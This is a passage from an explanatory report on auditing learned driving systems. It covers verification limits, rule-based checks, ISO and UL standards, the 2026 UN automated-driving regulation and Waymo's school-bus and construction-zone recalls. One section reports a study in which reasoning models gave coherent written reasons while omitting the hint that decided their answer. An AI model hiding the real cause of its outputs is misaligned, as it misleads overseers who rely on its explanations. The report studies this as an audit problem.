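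Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Katz and colleagues still proved properties of networks of this size with a verifier called Reluplex, which rules out most cases without examining them. The networks came from a collision-avoidance system for aircraft and had only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Later verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, can handle some image networks with millions of weights.

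For image networks, the verifier usually proves only that the network's answer for one picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. For a planner, the equivalent would be proving that the path moves by no more than 10 centimetres. This rules out some surprising failures on pictures almost identical to that one, but a network that ignored pedestrians completely could still pass, since small changes to the pixels would not alter its path.

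Proving how a driving network will behave is hard partly because its input is so large (AutoE2E takes in 41 million numbers), but a faster verifier would not be enough. A proof that a car stops for pedestrians would need a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and networks are trained because nobody could write that definition. The proofs about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) don't need one because they start from distances and speeds, which are assumed to be correct.

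### Do a model's own explanations give the real cause?

Some driving models can describe their decisions in words, for example "slowing down for the red light". An inspector would find this far easier to read than a list of features, but the description may be wrong about what made the car brake.

Suppose a model has learned to brake when the brake lights of the car ahead come on. It has also learned, from texts written by people, to mention the red light at junctions where cars are stopping. Most recordings show both a red light and a braking car, so the model's explanations look right. The mismatch between its explanations and its braking appears only when one cue is present without the other, for instance when the light is red and no other car is there. The model might then drive on, or stop for some other reason.

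Researchers can test an explanation, such as that a model plans to stop because of a red light, by editing the picture, as Gagvani and colleagues did with their planner. If the model still plans to stop after they turn the light green, the red light was at most one of several causes.

A sensible description of a road scene is weak evidence that a model has used the picture. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models that take in pictures and text questions about road scenes. The models often gave plausible answers even when the pictures were badly degraded or missing, so they must have drawn on general knowledge or on the wording of the question.

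A more direct test comes from language models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both are older language models, so the percentages may not apply to current driving networks. But the experiment shows that a model can give coherent reasons for an answer and omit the one that decided it.

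### Written rules around a learned planner

Even if nobody can be sure what a network will output, software can check each output before the car acts on it, as Waymo's checking layer and InterFuser's safety controller do.

The RSS distance formula could serve as such a check. When a car and the one ahead are both travelling at 20 m/s, the formula requires a gap of 40.4 metres. If the network's output would put the car 30 metres behind, the rule overrides it and the car brakes. Engineers can read, test and prove this rule without knowing what the network has learned.

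However, the rule needs a distance, and that distance may come from the network being checked. In the earlier example of a camera tilted down by one degree, the network placed a point 30 metres ahead at 46 metres. The check would then approve the plan, because 46 metres is more than the required 40.4. InterFuser's controller has this weakness because it uses the network's own list of surrounding objects. A separate sensor, such as radar with its own software, would make the check more independent.

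A rule layer also checks only what someone has written a rule for. A car can keep a safe distance from all other vehicles while it drives past a school bus that is letting children out. Vetoing the network's action is also safe only if the alternative is safe, and braking hard for an obstacle that doesn't exist may not be.

The layer can still help with an audit if it records every veto. Engineers can then compare the number of vetoes per 1,000 miles before and after an update. A sudden rise would suggest that the new network has learned something it should not have, even if the rules prevented any harm.

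### What the safety standards ask for

Four documents shape how carmakers argue that a system is safe. They are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires them.

| Document | Main concern | What it means for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Faults in a car's electronics and software | Developers grade each hazard, trace requirements and test the code, with stricter methods for worse hazards |
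| ISO 21448 (2022) | Danger without any fault, such as a camera system that misjudges a scene in low sun | Developers look for the conditions that trigger errors and try to reduce the number of unknown dangerous situations |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Developers set safety requirements for the network and its data, argue that it meets them and monitor it in use |
| UL 4600 (first edition, 2020) | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | Developers write a safety case for the whole system and keep it up to date |

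ISO 26262 fits neural networks badly because it addresses hazards caused by malfunctions. A network that overlooks a pedestrian may be computing exactly what its weights determine on a fault-free computer, which is not a malfunction under the standard. ISO 21448 covers such cases, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds detail on data and training.

A safety case is a written argument that connects a claim to evidence. The claim might be that the car stays behind school buses with flashing lights. The argument could be that the car detects the lights, gives them priority over other goals, and did so in 3,000 varied tests. The UL 4600 safety standard doesn't prescribe a pass mark for driving, but a reader can challenge any step, such as by asking whether the tests included buses seen from a side street. After changing the network, the developer has to consider which steps still hold.

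All four rely on evidence about data, tests and operation rather than explanations of individual weights, so the quality of the audit depends on how thoroughly the assessor looks for gaps.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026), it adopted two identical sets, one under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals, and one under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but doesn't provide for this. The rules don't cover driver-assistance systems.

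The 1958 version is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of draft Regulation No. 185 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one fifth object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027.

The draft's central principle is that an automated system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). Manufacturers need an audited system for managing safety, credible test tools and a data recorder in the car (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case and monitor the vehicles after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

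Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach technology neutral. A maker can therefore seek approval for a neural network without translating it into rules. The approach is realistic, since a fixed set of tests would encourage developers to train for those tests. But "competent and careful" has no numerical threshold, so two authorities could judge the same safety case differently.

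In a list dated 2 October on GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposes changes including more uniform audits and an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, which are likely when the fleet consists of exact copies.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator, NHTSA, investigates afterwards. Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service on 3 September 2026, and the same day NHTSA opened an inquiry into the data behind Tesla's certification (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). That inquiry concerns vehicle standards. A separate NHTSA investigation concerns the driving behaviour of Tesla's FSD, and Ott reported that it had grown to 62 complaints by December 2025.

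Waymo has made the best-documented attempt to fix a driving fault. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In a request for information, NHTSA described a Waymo car that came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children who were getting off, and drove around the bus.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes drove on after stopping for a school bus. Its software had long included features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the stopped car as being in the bus's way and moved it on. Waymo did not specify in the report whether the new prediction method was a neural network,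 although its general descriptions make that likely. Either way, a change to the prediction software made an unchanged feature cause trouble.

Waymo recorded the first known event on 22 September and found the cause in October. It sent out a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The report's only evidence that the fix worked is the phrase "following successful validation". It gives no number of tests, no failure rate and no description of the scenes tested, so nobody outside Waymo could check the claim.

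Other evidence soon raised doubts. The school district in Austin, Texas, provided seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, and an official told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, describes an incident on 12 January 2026, after the fix. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus. Retraining the car's network would not correct a person's wrong answer, though a better network might not have needed a person's help.

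In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents occurred after the fix (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). The regulator also wants to "identify the causes" of those later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

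Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is meaningful evidence, because at the earlier rate of 12 citations in about seven weeks, 20 school weeks would have brought more than 30. But citations depend on somebody recording the violation, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many school buses the cars met. If Waymo kept improving the software after November 2025, the lack of citations since March is also weak evidence about the original fix.

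A second recall followed a similar course. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how the cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June.

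The restriction was the easiest part of this remedy for outsiders to verify, because a car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a construction zone there. The software fix is harder to judge. The report attributes the events to giving other hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. An inspector would test for the priority fault with zones the car clearly detects, and for the recognition fault with signs and cones it might overlook. The report lists improvements for both faults but includes no test results for either.
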